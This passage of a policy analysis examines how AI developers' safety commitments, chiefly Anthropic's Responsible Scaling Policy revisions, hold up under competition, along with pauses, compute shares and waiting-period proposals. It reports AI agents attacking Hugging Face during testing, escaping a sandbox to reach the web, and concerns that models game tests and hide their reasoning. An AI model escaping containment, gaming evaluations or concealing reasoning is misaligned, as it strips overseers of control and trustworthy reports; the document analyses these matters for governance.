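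### Whether the top is high enough

Even if rivals copied all of Anthropic's best practices, Mowshowitz's objection that those practices are woefully inadequate would still stand. The index panel largely agrees that they are inadequate. Anthropic has the highest overall grade but only a D+ for existential safety, and panellists called the whole industry's efforts in that area "entirely inadequate". Anthropic's Evan Hubinger has said the company is trying to act responsibly but does not yet have a plan for keeping a superintelligence aligned with human interests, LBC reported.

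The break-even formula shows what follows if they are right. Rivals that copy a careful developer perfectly lower their risk only to its level, so taking part can reduce a rival's risk by at most *r* − *c*, the rival's risk minus the careful developer's. If those risks are 20 and 10 per cent, perfect copying reduces the rival's risk by 10 percentage points. If the careful developer's risk is really 18 per cent, the reduction is only 2 points, and a race that added more than 2 points of risk would outweigh it.

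Mowshowitz also doubts that rivals would copy the parts that matter. He supports Amodei's proposal for a law requiring audited risk reports, but he can't see how to specify a report that would be hard for xAI or Meta to game. He points out that Anthropic wrote a separate safety framework to satisfy California's law and keeps its Responsible Scaling Policy alongside it.

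## Writing safety commitments that hold under competition

No law requires Anthropic to have its Responsible Scaling Policy, so the company can keep it separate from the framework it wrote for California. Anthropic wrote the policy and judges its own compliance, and its board can approve a new version. A safety commitment matters most when it is hard to keep, which is also when a company has the strongest reason to rewrite it.

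### Kinds of commitment

| Commitment | Example | Who can enforce it | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unconditional | Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its safeguards fell behind | Its own board | The company rewrites it as rivals close in |
| Conditional on rivals | Anthropic's 2026 promise to delay if it is well ahead | Its own board | The condition never holds, or nobody can tell whether it does |
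| Legally binding | California's frontier AI law, SB 53 | The state's attorney general | The law asks for little, or the fine costs less than complying |
| Checked by outsiders | METR's review of Anthropic's internal data | Nobody, though evaluators can publish | Evaluators raise the alarm and the company carries on |

An unconditional safety commitment is very useful if rivals believe it. In Armstrong's race model, an entrant bound to a high enough minimum level of safety added no risk. But this holds only if the entrant can't withdraw the commitment, and a company that can amend its own policy can always withdraw it.

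A promise to stop only if rivals also stop is easier to keep, because the company never has to stop alone. But the company has to know what its rivals are doing, and developers hide their unreleased models.

SB 53, which took effect in January 2026, requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it. A developer can still write a modest framework, or revise it if it publishes its reasons, and the penalty for each violation is at most $1 million. Anthropic earned that much about every eight minutes in the third quarter of 2026. But the law covers all the large developers at once, and voluntary promises helped produce it. *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0*, a comparison of the old and new policies by the research institute GovAI, notes that company frameworks served as a foundation for SB 53, New York's RAISE Act and the EU's AI Act. A company's promise can therefore do lasting good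 even if the company later weakens it.

Outside evaluators can tell the public what is happening, but they can't stop it. METR reported in November that Anthropic's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but nothing in the arrangement obliged Anthropic to slow down. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026) reports that Sam McCandlish, the co-founder who leads much of Anthropic's safety work, conceded that the company had redacted a lot of METR's report, partly for commercial reasons and partly to avoid showing others how to go faster.

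Anthropic's computing contracts are much harder to escape than its safety policy. Amazon can sue if Anthropic buys too little capacity, but no contract lets anyone sue over a training run that the 2023 policy would have stopped. Some campaigners are trying to use general law instead. The Center for AI Safety's *Anthropic Accused of Recklessness as it Goes Public* reports that on 12 November four advocacy groups sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX to halt what they call an "unlawful path to disaster".

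### Telling erosion from honest revision

Developers of a new technology are bound to get some of their early rules wrong, so changing a commitment doesn't necessarily mean breaking it. The timing is probably the best clue to why a company loosened a rule. A company that does so long before the rule would matter may well have learned something, but if the rule was a week away from delaying a product, the company more likely wanted to avoid the delay.

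The company should also explain the change in enough detail for a reader to disagree with it. This is a weak test on its own, because anyone can write a good justification for a decision made for other reasons. It is harder to fake an equally strict replacement rule, one that would stop the company in at least as many of the situations the old rule was meant for. It also matters whether anyone outside management could have objected in time, and whether they could have blocked the change or only complained.

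A company can pass some of these tests and fail others. In particular, it can be perfectly candid about weakening a promise.

### The Responsible Scaling Policy from 2023 to 2026

Anthropic's first policy set out AI Safety Levels, which matched stronger safeguards to more dangerous models. The wording on pausing has changed a great deal since then.

| Version | What Anthropic promised about pausing |
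|---|---|
| 1.0, September 2023 | To pause training of more powerful models if scaling outran its safety procedures |
| 2.0, October 2024 | Not to train or deploy models capable of catastrophic harm without safeguards that kept the risk acceptable |
| 3.0, February 2026 | To delay only in certain situations that depend on its competitors |
| 3.1 to 3.4, April to July 2026 | The same, with a statement that it remains free to pause in other cases |

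The 2023 text, which PC Gamer quotes, said the system "implicitly requires us to temporarily pause training of more powerful models" in that situation. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2024) made the promise broader and more explicit and called it a public commitment.

Several early revisions look like ordinary learning. In its published change log, Anthropic (2026) reports that one round of tests in the first year finished three days after a three-month deadline, and that some tests lacked basic techniques for drawing out a model's abilities. Version 2.0 extended the interval to six months because, according to Anthropic, rushing made the tests worse. The company admitted the lapse and its reason is believable, but it did relax a deadline it had just missed. The same version also added a threshold for models that can significantly speed up AI development, so it did not only loosen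 the policy.

A smaller change in May 2025 looks worse. Anthropic's security standard for its third safety level, ASL-3, had required protection against all insiders except highly sophisticated ones working for a state. On 14 May the company dropped the requirement for all sophisticated insiders, and eight days later it released Claude Opus 4 under that standard. It said that few employees could steal a model and that the main danger at this level came from large numbers of users bypassing its safeguards. That may be right, but Anthropic made the change just before the old rule would have applied, and did not replace it with anything equally strict.

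### Dropping the unilateral pause

By early 2026 a more important threshold was close. On 10 February Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6 could not yet automate the work of a junior AI researcher, but said that ruling this out was increasingly difficult and required more subjective judgement than it liked. Once a model crossed that threshold, the policy then in force required Anthropic to show how it had dealt with the risk of the model pursuing its own goals, or else to stop. Two weeks later, Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced that entire policy.

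Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), the July update, still describes a collective action problem. Anthropic argues that the total risk depends on every developer, so if one paused while others continued with weak safeguards, the least careful would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research and influence the rest. Anthropic therefore lists what it will do by itself separately from what it thinks the whole industry should do, and says it cannot commit to the second list alone. It acknowledges that the situation it fears has "not yet arisen" but thinks it likely enough to prepare for.

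The employee who led the rewrite said they had pushed for the change for about a year, which is some evidence that Opus 4.6 didn't prompt it. They also said that Anthropic had always reserved the right to revise key commitments if other developers did not follow similar ones. People still came to believe that the company had committed to pausing alone, and the employee accepted that Anthropic was responsible for that impression.

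Many close observers think Anthropic broke its commitments, according to Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Responsible Scaling Policy v3*. Some of them now expect the company to work on safety but do little that would interfere with its business plans. They ask why anyone else should make such a promise if even Anthropic can't. Heidy Khlaaf, chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, says the policy focused from the start on distant catastrophes at the expense of harm that AI does now, and that Anthropic was dropping a "veneer of safety".

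Anthropic's argument has some merit, since OpenAI and Google would not have stopped just because it did. But that was also true in 2023, when Anthropic made the promise. Since then, the amount Anthropic would give up by keeping it has grown considerably. The escape clause also weakens the case for the rewrite. It already let Anthropic relax its safeguards once a rival behaved recklessly, so Anthropic didn't need to drop the commitment before one had.

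### What took its place

Version 3.4 contains three commitments that depend on competitors, and two of these commitments can require a delay. They apply to "highly capable" models, those past a newer and more demanding threshold for automating AI research. If Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and has clear evidence that no competitor is about to build one, it will delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead. If it has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model can make that argument, it will delay until its own safety is at least as good as theirs. If a single competitor adopts a better safeguard that Anthropic could match at similar cost, Anthropic will make a significant effort to match it, but won't necessarily delay.

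The duty to delay applies if Anthropic is far ahead or if all its close rivals are careful. Neither condition appears to hold in December 2026. OpenAI is too close for Anthropic to be confident of a long lead. No company scored above D+ for existential safety in the summer's AI Safety Index, so there isn't strong evidence that every close rival has the danger under control. The duty lapses in a tight race against a careless rival, which is where most of the danger lies according to the race models.

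Anthropic says it would strongly consider pausing in other circumstances, and in November it chose to put off its next pretraining run. But it can decide differently next time without breaking any promise.

The replacement is stricter about disclosure. Every three to six months Anthropic must publish a Risk Report that describes its models' dangers and explains whether the benefits justify them. At least 200 employees see the unredacted version. If the company's case for going ahead relies heavily on the claim that rivals' models are dangerous anyway, the board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust must both approve the report. Since April the trust has also been able to demand an outside review, and it must approve the reviewers, who can't have a financial interest in the company.

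The trust has less say over the policy itself. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer, who is in charge of carrying out the policy, propose changes, and the board approves them after consulting the trust. The trustees can refuse a Risk Report but can't directly veto a new version of the policy that removes this power. They could replace the directors they elected, but that would be slow and drastic.

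Anthropic also publishes a Frontier Safety Roadmap, a list of goals that it describes as ambitious but not hard commitments. One goal was to build an internal system that finds jailbreaks in its biological and chemical weapons filters at least as well as all the outsiders in its reward programme combined. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) records that the company met this goal on 6 October, nearly three months early. The work was useful and its result measurable. An earlier goal, which the company also met, was only to launch some ambitious security projects. Neither goal required Anthropic to hold back a model if the company missed it.

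Version 3.0 is well explained but lax. The February change openly weakened the central promise in exchange for better reporting. Its timing is suspicious but not conclusive. The people best placed to object could only give advice.

### A threshold that moved

The current policy's threshold for automated research has changed twice since February. A model crosses it if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at competitive cost, or if AI progress accelerates dramatically, probably in part because of AI itself. In April Anthropic clarified that "dramatically" meant doubling the rate at which AI capabilities improve, not doubling researchers' productivity, which might speed up progress much less. In July it added that a steady or slowing rate would not count, even if progress would have been far slower without AI.

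Both changes narrowed the definition. By McCandlish's account, Anthropic had arranged METR's study earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, so it revised the test when it had reason to think the test would soon matter. METR then estimated that capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with an interval from 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* reports that Ajeya Cotra of METR concluded from the report and the policy that the threshold "has already been crossed". The July revision may have helped Anthropic little, because METR found an actual acceleration rather than a steady rate sustained by AI.

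METR's central estimate falls almost exactly on the threshold, so Anthropic could reasonably disagree. McCandlish promised in early November to publish the company's own view of where it stood. Even if he agrees with Cotra, the policy would not by itself require a pause, and any delay would depend on Anthropic's rivals. Anthropic would have to obtain an outside review of any heavily redacted Risk Report and carry out the security and monitoring work it has planned for that level.

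### OpenAI's promise of computing power

In July 2023 OpenAI formed a team under Ilya Sutskever and Jan Leike to work out within four years how to control AI much smarter than people. It promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power it had secured by then. Fortune reported in May 2024, citing half a dozen people familiar with the team, that the team never received close to that share and that OpenAI's leaders repeatedly refused its requests for chips. Leike wrote when he left that his team had sometimes been "struggling for compute". OpenAI dissolved the team that month.

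OpenAI failed to carry out this promise, rather than revising it. It never explained how to calculate the 20 per cent, so outsiders could not check whether it had complied and the team could not point to a precise amount it was owed. The promise was also smaller than it sounded, because the phrase "to date" limited it to the computing power OpenAI had at the time. If a company's computing power triples every year, a fifth of what it has today will be 6.7 per cent of the total in one year, 2.2 per cent in two and 0.7 per cent in three. OpenAI could have handed over every chip it promised and still been using very little of its computing power on the problem by 2026.

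OpenAI changed a different commitment in April 2025, when it updated the framework that sets safeguards for its most dangerous models. It wrote that it might adjust its requirements if another developer released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It said it would first confirm that the risks had actually changed, announce the adjustment publicly, and determine that the adjustment would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. It also said it would keep its own safeguards more protective than the other developer's.

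OpenAI's clause is better drafted than Anthropic's current policy on one point. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can show that a rival has released something dangerous, whereas Anthropic has to delay only if it has good evidence about its rivals. That evidence is usually poor, and when it is, only OpenAI remains bound. But OpenAI judges for itself whether its conditions are met. Two companies with the same clause could each decide that the other was reckless and lower their safeguards in turn, while both believed they were still the more careful.

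### How much computing goes to safety

Anthropic is one of the few developers to have published the share of its computing that goes to safety. It examined one week, from 13 to 20 July 2026, and found that about 6 per cent of the computing it used for AI research and development went to safety work, such as alignment, safety evaluations and interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model (Infobae's *Anthropic propone tres mediciones para comprender el ritmo de desarrollo* (2026)). For research that AI agents carried out, the share was 12 per cent.

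The total excludes computing for customers. Tom's Hardware estimates that research, training and Anthropic's own use of Claude took about two-thirds of the company's computing in the first half of the year, so safety research probably took about 4 per cent of the whole. Six per cent is a small share of the research computing budget, but at that half-year's rate of spending it comes to roughly $700 million a year, which is a great deal of money for safety research.

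Anthropic calls the figure conservative. The Indian Express' *Claude now leads a quarter of Anthropic’s work on next-generation AI* explains that when computing advanced safety and capability equally, Anthropic counted it as capability work. Anthropic also says, in Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work*, that some safety research relies more on skilled people than on chips. A company could therefore double its safety staff without moving the percentage much. Mathur's *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* reports that Anthropic had already moved dozens of technical staff to alignment, security, monitoring and safeguards before it announced in November that more than 100 others would follow.

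One week is a small sample, and a large training run in that week would have lowered the safety share. Anthropic says in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* that it would expect the numbers to shift if developers coordinated on pacing. It has not committed to a minimum share, so the 6 per cent describes only what it did in July. The figure is close to the 5 per cent starting point in Gan's race model and far below the 25 per cent at which the race became noticeably safer.

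A promised share of computing for safety would need auditing. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that each company log all its computing by chip-hours and purpose, so that auditors can separate work on capabilities from everything else. They think their basic method would fail against a company determined to cheat, but that extra checks could limit the error to about 6 per cent. Auditors could then detect a large shift away from capabilities research. But if the error is 6 per cent of all computing, it is as large as the safety share the auditors would be measuring.

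### What staff and critics say

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's research on safeguards, resigned in February 2026. He wrote in a public letter that he had repeatedly seen, at the company and elsewhere, how hard it was for people to let their values govern their actions. Jacob Coxon left in September, after three years of research at OpenAI and Anthropic. According to Fortune (2026), he wrote that OpenAI's staff had not absorbed what was at stake, while Anthropic's staff understood it well but were "locked in a race to get there first" because they believed no rival would be as responsible.

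Two current Anthropic employees publicly agreed with Coxon, according to AP's *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development*. Evan Hubinger also replied, saying that he considered today's models low risk but worried about future AI that repeatedly improves itself, and that the company was not clearly on track to solve alignment (The Rundown AI's *Anthropic exit raises doubts about its safety message*). Coxon's account closely matches the reasoning in version 3.0. Both describe a company that feels it can't stop because others won't, but Coxon and Anthropic disagree about whether that excuses it.

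In November Axios reported similar worries from more than two dozen people familiar with discussions inside Anthropic and OpenAI. Many employees questioned whether the companies' strongest unreleased models were safe to release, and some wanted training to stop, according to Daily Sabah's *Anthropic, OpenAI face safety concerns over unreleased AI models*. They worried that reinforcement learning teaches models to game their tests, and that models increasingly hide their reasoning. Some feared that executives would put profit before safety. IBTimes UK's *AI Staffers at Anthropic and OpenAI Reportedly Warn Unreleased Models* quotes Anthropic's reply that it might "slow down or hold back even when it costs us".

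These people know things that outsiders don't, and many presumably own shares that would lose value if the public took their warnings seriously, which makes their stated fears believable. Their testimony is less useful for deciding whether either company has broken a specific promise, because most of them are anonymous and the published accounts don't connect their concerns to any policy clause.

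*What could be more topical on the EAF* reports an allegation that Anthropic put secret non-disparagement clauses in its severance agreements and backed down only after OpenAI was criticized for a similar practice. Under Anthropic's current scaling policy, such clauses may not prevent anyone from raising safety concerns. Employees can also report violations anonymously, and the board receives quarterly summaries.

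The Center for AI Safety, a nonprofit, organised the harshest public criticism. On 18 November, the day before Anthropic's shares began trading, it published a statement concluding that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company". The National's *Anthropic IPO not worth 'risking lives of loved ones', petitioners say* (2026) reported at least 80 prominent signatories, and the total later passed 1,000. They include the Nobel laureates Oliver Hart and Sheldon Glashow, and Igor Babuschkin, a co-founder of Anthropic's competitor xAI, according to Mint's *Anthropic is not a safe AI company?*. Some people who want AI to develop faster also backed the statement.

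The statement accuses Anthropic of racing to build AI that improves itself, of undercutting its own safety pledges, and of lobbying for regulation that suits it. The policy texts support the charge about pledges, and the prospectus supports the charge about racing, since Anthropic tells investors there that using Claude to build its successors gives it an advantage. The lobbying charge is harder to judge because the Center says Anthropic tried to weaken bills in California and New York, but the company has publicly supported stronger oversight.

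The statement doesn't say whether the world would be safer without Anthropic, so someone who accepts Carlsmith's argument for working there could agree with the headline. The Center says such criticism is rare because Anthropic's leaders built most of the organisations that work on AI safety and are roughly their only funders, which makes researchers afraid to criticise the company. That fear could also keep researchers from objecting to a weakened promise. "Only funders" is probably an exaggeration, but the founders have pledged to give away 80 per cent of their equity, and the stock market listing made those gifts far larger.

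### The Pentagon's terms

In the same week of February 2026 that it dropped the pause commitment, Anthropic kept another commitment at considerable risk. Its terms barred using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon, which had given Anthropic a contract worth up to $200 million the year before, demanded the right to use Claude for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused, and the government designated the company a supply-chain risk, a label that discourages defence contractors from using its products.

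Anthropic's finance chief told a court in March that the government's actions could cost the company billions of dollars in revenue that year. Its revenue still grew enormously, but nobody could have counted on that in February. A federal court in California ruled in August that one designation was unconstitutional retaliation, but an appeals court upheld another by two votes to one in September, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer. Anthropic has asked the full appeals court to rehear the case.

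The refusal is good evidence that Anthropic will keep at least some principles when money is at stake. It is weaker evidence about whether the company would stop a training run. The refusal put revenue at risk but left Anthropic free to build its next model, and it probably helped with recruitment. A long pause would threaten Anthropic's place at the frontier, which the company regards as the source of its influence. Mowshowitz thinks Anthropic has sometimes done the right thing when it hurt the company in the near term, and sometimes has not.

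How the promise was written may also explain why it held. Anthropic had ruled out two particular uses, and the Pentagon asked it to allow them by a fixed date, so everyone could see whether it gave in. Under the scaling policy, Anthropic instead has to judge whether progress has accelerated "dramatically" or whether an argument is "strong", so managers who want to continue can nearly always find an honest-sounding reason to do so.

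### Terms that would be harder to drop

A founder drafting a new commitment could start with the amendment clause, requiring that any weakening take effect only after six months and never apply to a model already in training. Under that rule, the May 2025 security change would not have applied to Claude Opus 4, and the old rules would have stayed in force until late August after the February 2026 rewrite. The delay would have given critics and employees time to organise, and trustees who objected time to replace directors. A simpler option would be to give the trustees a veto over weaker versions instead of a right to be consulted.

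An outside evaluator could decide whether a model has crossed a threshold. Cotra and Anthropic may disagree about the November figures, but under the present policy only Anthropic's opinion counts. The evaluator would need access to the unredacted data and funding from a source other than Anthropic.

If a promise depends on what rivals do, the company should keep its safeguards in place unless it can show that a rival has made them pointless, as in OpenAI's clause. An outsider should also check that claim, since every developer has an interest in believing the worst of its competitors.

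The promise also has to be one that the developer can survive keeping. An open-ended pause could make a developer lose its competitive position, so its board will look for a way to avoid pausing as soon as the rule applies. A promise to hold a model back for up to three months when an evaluator finds that it has crossed a threshold would be much less ambitious. But Anthropic has enough cash to survive such a delay, so its board would find it harder to argue that it had no choice but to break the promise.

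## Deciding when to delay or stop a run

A developer can slow down by holding a finished model back for three months, starting pretraining later, keeping a new model away from its own researchers, or stopping training altogether. These choices guard against different dangers. Keeping a model off the market prevents customers from misusing it, but it does not prevent harm during internal testing, which is when OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face.

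| Choice | What would trigger it | What it costs | How an outsider could check |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay pretraining | Security too weak to protect the new model, or doubts about alignment | Idle or reassigned chips, and a later product | Compare the planned start date with the company's computing logs |
| Withhold a finished model | Signs that criminals could misuse it, or that it ignores instructions | Sales, and part of the lead over rivals | Customers can see it isn't on sale, but only insiders may know it exists |
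| Limit internal use | Evidence that it could greatly speed up work on its successor | Slower research | Inspect the records of every job that used the model |
| Stop | No convincing argument that the next model would be safe | Eventually, the business | Monitor data centres and audit the use of chips |

A board that delays pretraining must decide before it knows what the model can do, so it can judge only whether the company's safeguards are ready. A board that withholds a finished model can base its decision on tests of that model, but the company may still use it to build the next one. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines pacing as controlling when developers in a country, or worldwide, build AIs above a given level of capability. Delaying a release doesn't meet that definition because the developer has already built the model.

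The trigger for a complete stop is the vaguest. OpenAI wrote in November that it would rather never build superintelligence than surrender human control, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). OpenAI has not said what evidence would persuade it to stop, and neither has Anthropic, which has made its own promise to stop.

### What six weeks of waiting costs

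Suppose a developer rents a million chips at $2 an hour for a pretraining run and leaves them idle for six weeks. The bill is

$$10^6 \times 24 \times 42 \times \$2 \approx \$2.0\text{ billion}$$

At most that much computing would be wasted, because the developer can use the chips for research or to serve customers instead. If customers wanted it, $2 billion of computing would bring in about $4 billion at Anthropic's second-quarter ratio of revenue to computing costs.

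The effect on later revenue could be much larger. If Anthropic's revenue kept growing by 47 per cent a quarter, as in the third, and the delay pushed all of the growth back by six weeks, revenue at any later date would be lower by

$$1 - 1.47^{-6/13} \approx 16\%$$

At the third quarter's rate, that is about $11 billion a year. This is a pessimistic case, because researchers can use a six-week delay to improve the run, so the model may not be six weeks late.

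The delay also uses up some of the developer's lead. Freedom Bunker's *Skynet With A Press Office* (2026) reports that Amodei calls six weeks "very substantial" because leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart. Six weeks is half of a three-month lead. In Armstrong's race model, halving the lead also halves the level of safety the leader can maintain, unless the leader started far enough ahead. A developer that uses up its lead by being cautious now may therefore have less room for caution later, when its models are more dangerous.

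Continuing a run under close monitoring also costs money. OpenAI estimates that its new monitoring system uses about 20 per cent as much computing as the inference it monitors. A developer that spends $10 billion a year on such inference would pay about $2 billion for monitoring, as much as the million idle chips would cost.

### The delays of 2026

Anthropic held back its Mythos model from February to June. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a sceptical commentary on the company, says that in April Anthropic called the model too dangerous for the public, and that an unauthorised group gained access to it on the day of the announcement. Withholding a model protects the public only if the developer can keep intruders out. In October Amodei wrote on X that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by waiting.

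OpenAI's first pause came immediately after the Hugging Face attack in July, when it halted frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could run code or use tools to reach the internet. On 7 August it determined that another model, Astra, might have reached the "Critical" level for hacking ability under its safety framework. In *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, OpenAI disclosed a two-week pause in reinforcement learning on the latest models it intended to release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run remained on hold while staff did smaller runs to test the safeguards.

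The same document contains an unusually precise rule for stopping. If OpenAI's monitors detect a likely breach of a critical security boundary, they alert the safety, security and research teams. Unless those teams can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false, the company expects them to pause the activity. The rule is meant for stopping a run that is going wrong, so it doesn't help a board decide whether to start one.

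According to Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026), OpenAI said the new measures were not simply a reaction to Hugging Face. Altman also acknowledged that OpenAI's unreleased models showed "various degrees of misalignment". Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026) reported that Anthropic responded that its own safeguards prevented behaviour that might require such a pause. Less than a month later, Amodei wrote that it would be a mistake to treat the attack as one company's failure, and that similar but less severe incidents had happened at Anthropic.

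Despite OpenAI's August repairs, its agents escaped from a secure test environment again, Kahn (2026) reported in late September in *OpenAI pauses training a second time*. An agent system in training, which should have had no internet access, had reached the web and contacted another company's chatbot. OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models. Business Standard's *OpenAI resumes training AI, blocks internet access over security risks* reported that the company had left a few connections open for purposes such as logging, and that its own agents found weaknesses in almost every one when it had them attack those connections. OpenAI resumed training in October with no internet access for those models. It later said the pause had a "real competitive cost" but gave no figure.

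OpenAI has since formalized how it decides whether to continue a run. Its *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published on 28 September, proposes that developers write structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. The aim is a safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind that aviation and nuclear power require, though OpenAI concedes that it can't yet make one as rigorous for AI. By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before release, according to its *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026). Staff who want to proceed must now argue for it, but OpenAI still judges whether the argument is good enough.

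Anthropic then delayed a run although no incident had forced it to. On 30 November Amodei announced that the company had moved pretraining of its next frontier model from November to January, a delay of at least six weeks, and would wait longer if the work was not satisfactory by then. The work includes better alignment training and highly restricted computing clusters that make the model harder to steal. Mathur reports that Anthropic has also found and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems. The company therefore seems to have had good reason to wait, although Amodei says that number is typical of what AI-driven searches are finding across the industry.

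Anthropic has also paused the general release of new frontier models until it can detect misuse better. As an experiment, it will wait 14 days before using any new model that advances the frontier in research on more capable models, though safety work is exempt. It is therefore using every option in the table except a complete stop.

Google kept releasing models through the same period, including four Gemini 4 models between mid-October and 18 November. Google says the last of these, Gemini 4 Neon, ranks first on an independent index of coding agents. In September, Google's Logan Kilpatrick had said the company was seeing early signs of recursive self-improvement, in which AI helps to build better AI. Google had begun the training for those releases earlier, so they can't show how it will respond to Anthropic's delay, but there is no sign yet that OpenAI's pauses slowed Google down. Anthropic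 also kept launching products. It released Claude Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's first essay on pacing, and Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November.

### The delay in the prospectus and in the essay

Anthropic had disclosed the delay on 26 October, five weeks before Amodei's essay. The company told investors in its S-1, as quoted by Tech Trenches, that it had "recently" decided to put off pretraining a new frontier base model "for more than a month" to protect its weights from theft. The disclosure appeared among the risk factors, with a warning that safety measures could reduce Anthropic's revenue and slow its progress relative to competitors.

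The two accounts are compatible on the length of the delay, since at least six weeks is more than a month, but they differ on the reasons for it. The quoted passage from the S-1 mentions only theft, whereas the essay also mentions alignment and presents the delay as a first step towards the law that Amodei wants. According to Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, the S-1 also says the call to pace the frontier "does not describe our own model development or release timelines". A month later, Amodei cited one of those timelines as evidence that Anthropic believed in pacing.

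Tech Trenches accepts that some delay happened, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk. But nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule, and the company decides for itself when the work is good enough to begin. The early disclosure is some evidence against the suspicion that Anthropic invented the delay for publicity after its shares were listed. It is also evidence that the delay began mainly as a security measure and that Amodei later gave it a broader meaning.

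### How much time the delays buy

The delay probably gains very little time. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (2026), Eli Lifland of the AI Futures Project estimates that it postpones dangerous capabilities by a median of two to three days, though he thinks this figure is slightly too low. The estimate comes from the group's model of how AI speeds up AI research. Researchers can use the model to compare when AI would reach given levels of ability with and without a delay, under a wide range of assumptions.

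The effect is so small because Anthropic's staff and existing models can keep finding better training methods during the six weeks, and the January run can use them. The AI Futures Project expects AI to contribute heavily to that work. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) calculate that AI alone makes progress about 1.7 times as fast. They base this on METR's estimate that Anthropic's progress has doubled in speed and METR's guess that AI accounts for about 80 per cent of the acceleration.

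OpenAI's Pachocki thinks surprising new abilities come mainly from better pretraining. If he is right, and if better pretraining depends more on size than on new methods, postponing a large run might delay those abilities by more than the estimated few days. The estimate also leaves out what Anthropic gains from better security. Preventing theft of the next model could be worth a six-week delay even if the delay did nothing to slow AI research.

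Limiting the internal use of new models has a larger effect. *A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) uses the AI Futures Project's model to estimate how long such waits would delay superintelligence.

| Wait before a new model may help build the next | Full automation of AI research (Lifland) | Automation of nearly all white-collar work (Lifland) | Superintelligence (Gould and Bostock) |
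|---|---|---|---|
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks | 37 days |
| 60 days | not given | not given | 126 days |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | 3.5–5 months | not given |

The total delay can be longer than a single wait because the wait applies to each new generation of models. Researchers carry on with the best model they already have, which is only slightly worse, so the delay doesn't grow much longer. A 14-day wait postpones superintelligence by 2.6 days for each day of waiting, and a 60-day wait by 2.1, so the first two weeks are the most valuable. Since all these figures come from one model, the agreement between Lifland and Gould and Bostock is not independent confirmation.

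The 14-day rule also has to last to have this effect. Lifland's figure is for a developer that follows the rule the whole time AI is taking over AI research, but Anthropic has promised only an experiment.

### A waiting period set by law

Amodei wants Congress to require every frontier developer to wait 60 to 90 days, with a qualified agency able to extend the wait considerably. He points out that recursive self-improvement is a matter of degree. AI companies have used models for years to speed up calculations on their chips and write code for filtering data. At the extreme, a model might build its successor, which builds another, with no person involved or able to understand the process. Amodei thinks AI may soon be capable of this and that no company should allow it.

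He compares the waiting period to a control rod in a nuclear reactor. Each time a developer trains a much more capable model, people get two or three months to study it before the developer uses it to help make the next one. The rule doesn't depend on anyone proving that the model is dangerous, so it is less open to argument than a safety case.

It would depend heavily on how "significantly greater" capabilities are defined, though. A developer could replace one large improvement with ten small ones, none significant enough to trigger the wait. Lifland's estimates assume that the law covers every incremental improvement from January 2027, an assumption he calls generous. The exemption for safety work could cause a similar problem, since research on making a model follow instructions, for example, can also make it more useful. Tech Trenches notes that Anthropic has not said whether anyone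 checks its own 14-day wait or logs which jobs use the new model.

Amodei also proposes that a government agency set capability thresholds and have the power to block models that cross them without adequate safeguards, including models a company uses only internally. Lifland supports giving the government this power but would rather limit how much computing companies may use for AI research. Nobody can yet measure a model's risk well enough to avoid disputes over which models to block, and a regulator can count chip-hours more easily.

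Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the video start-up Argil, called Amodei's essay the smartest version of a very dangerous idea. He objects that Amodei writes at length about aligning AI but not about controlling the officials who could shut it down. He also expects that rules suited to companies with large legal teams will keep newcomers out. Tech Trenches likewise argues that Anthropic, which has just raised over $80 billion, can easily pay for government tests and a three-month wait, while a smaller company approaching the frontier would face the same requirements with far less money.

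A start-up far from the frontier would escape these requirements, so the burden would fall on the few companies rich enough to come close to it. In the race models, extra competitors at the front usually raise the risk, so keeping them out might make the race safer. But the public would still have reason to worry if the company that gained from the barrier had also helped design it.

The blog's suspicions about timing are weaker. It notes that each of Anthropic's warnings this year has come close to a product launch or a financing event, and that the shares rose about 7 per cent on the morning of the essay. But Anthropic launches products and raises money so often that almost any date would be close to one, and, as the blog admits, index funds had to buy the shares that day.

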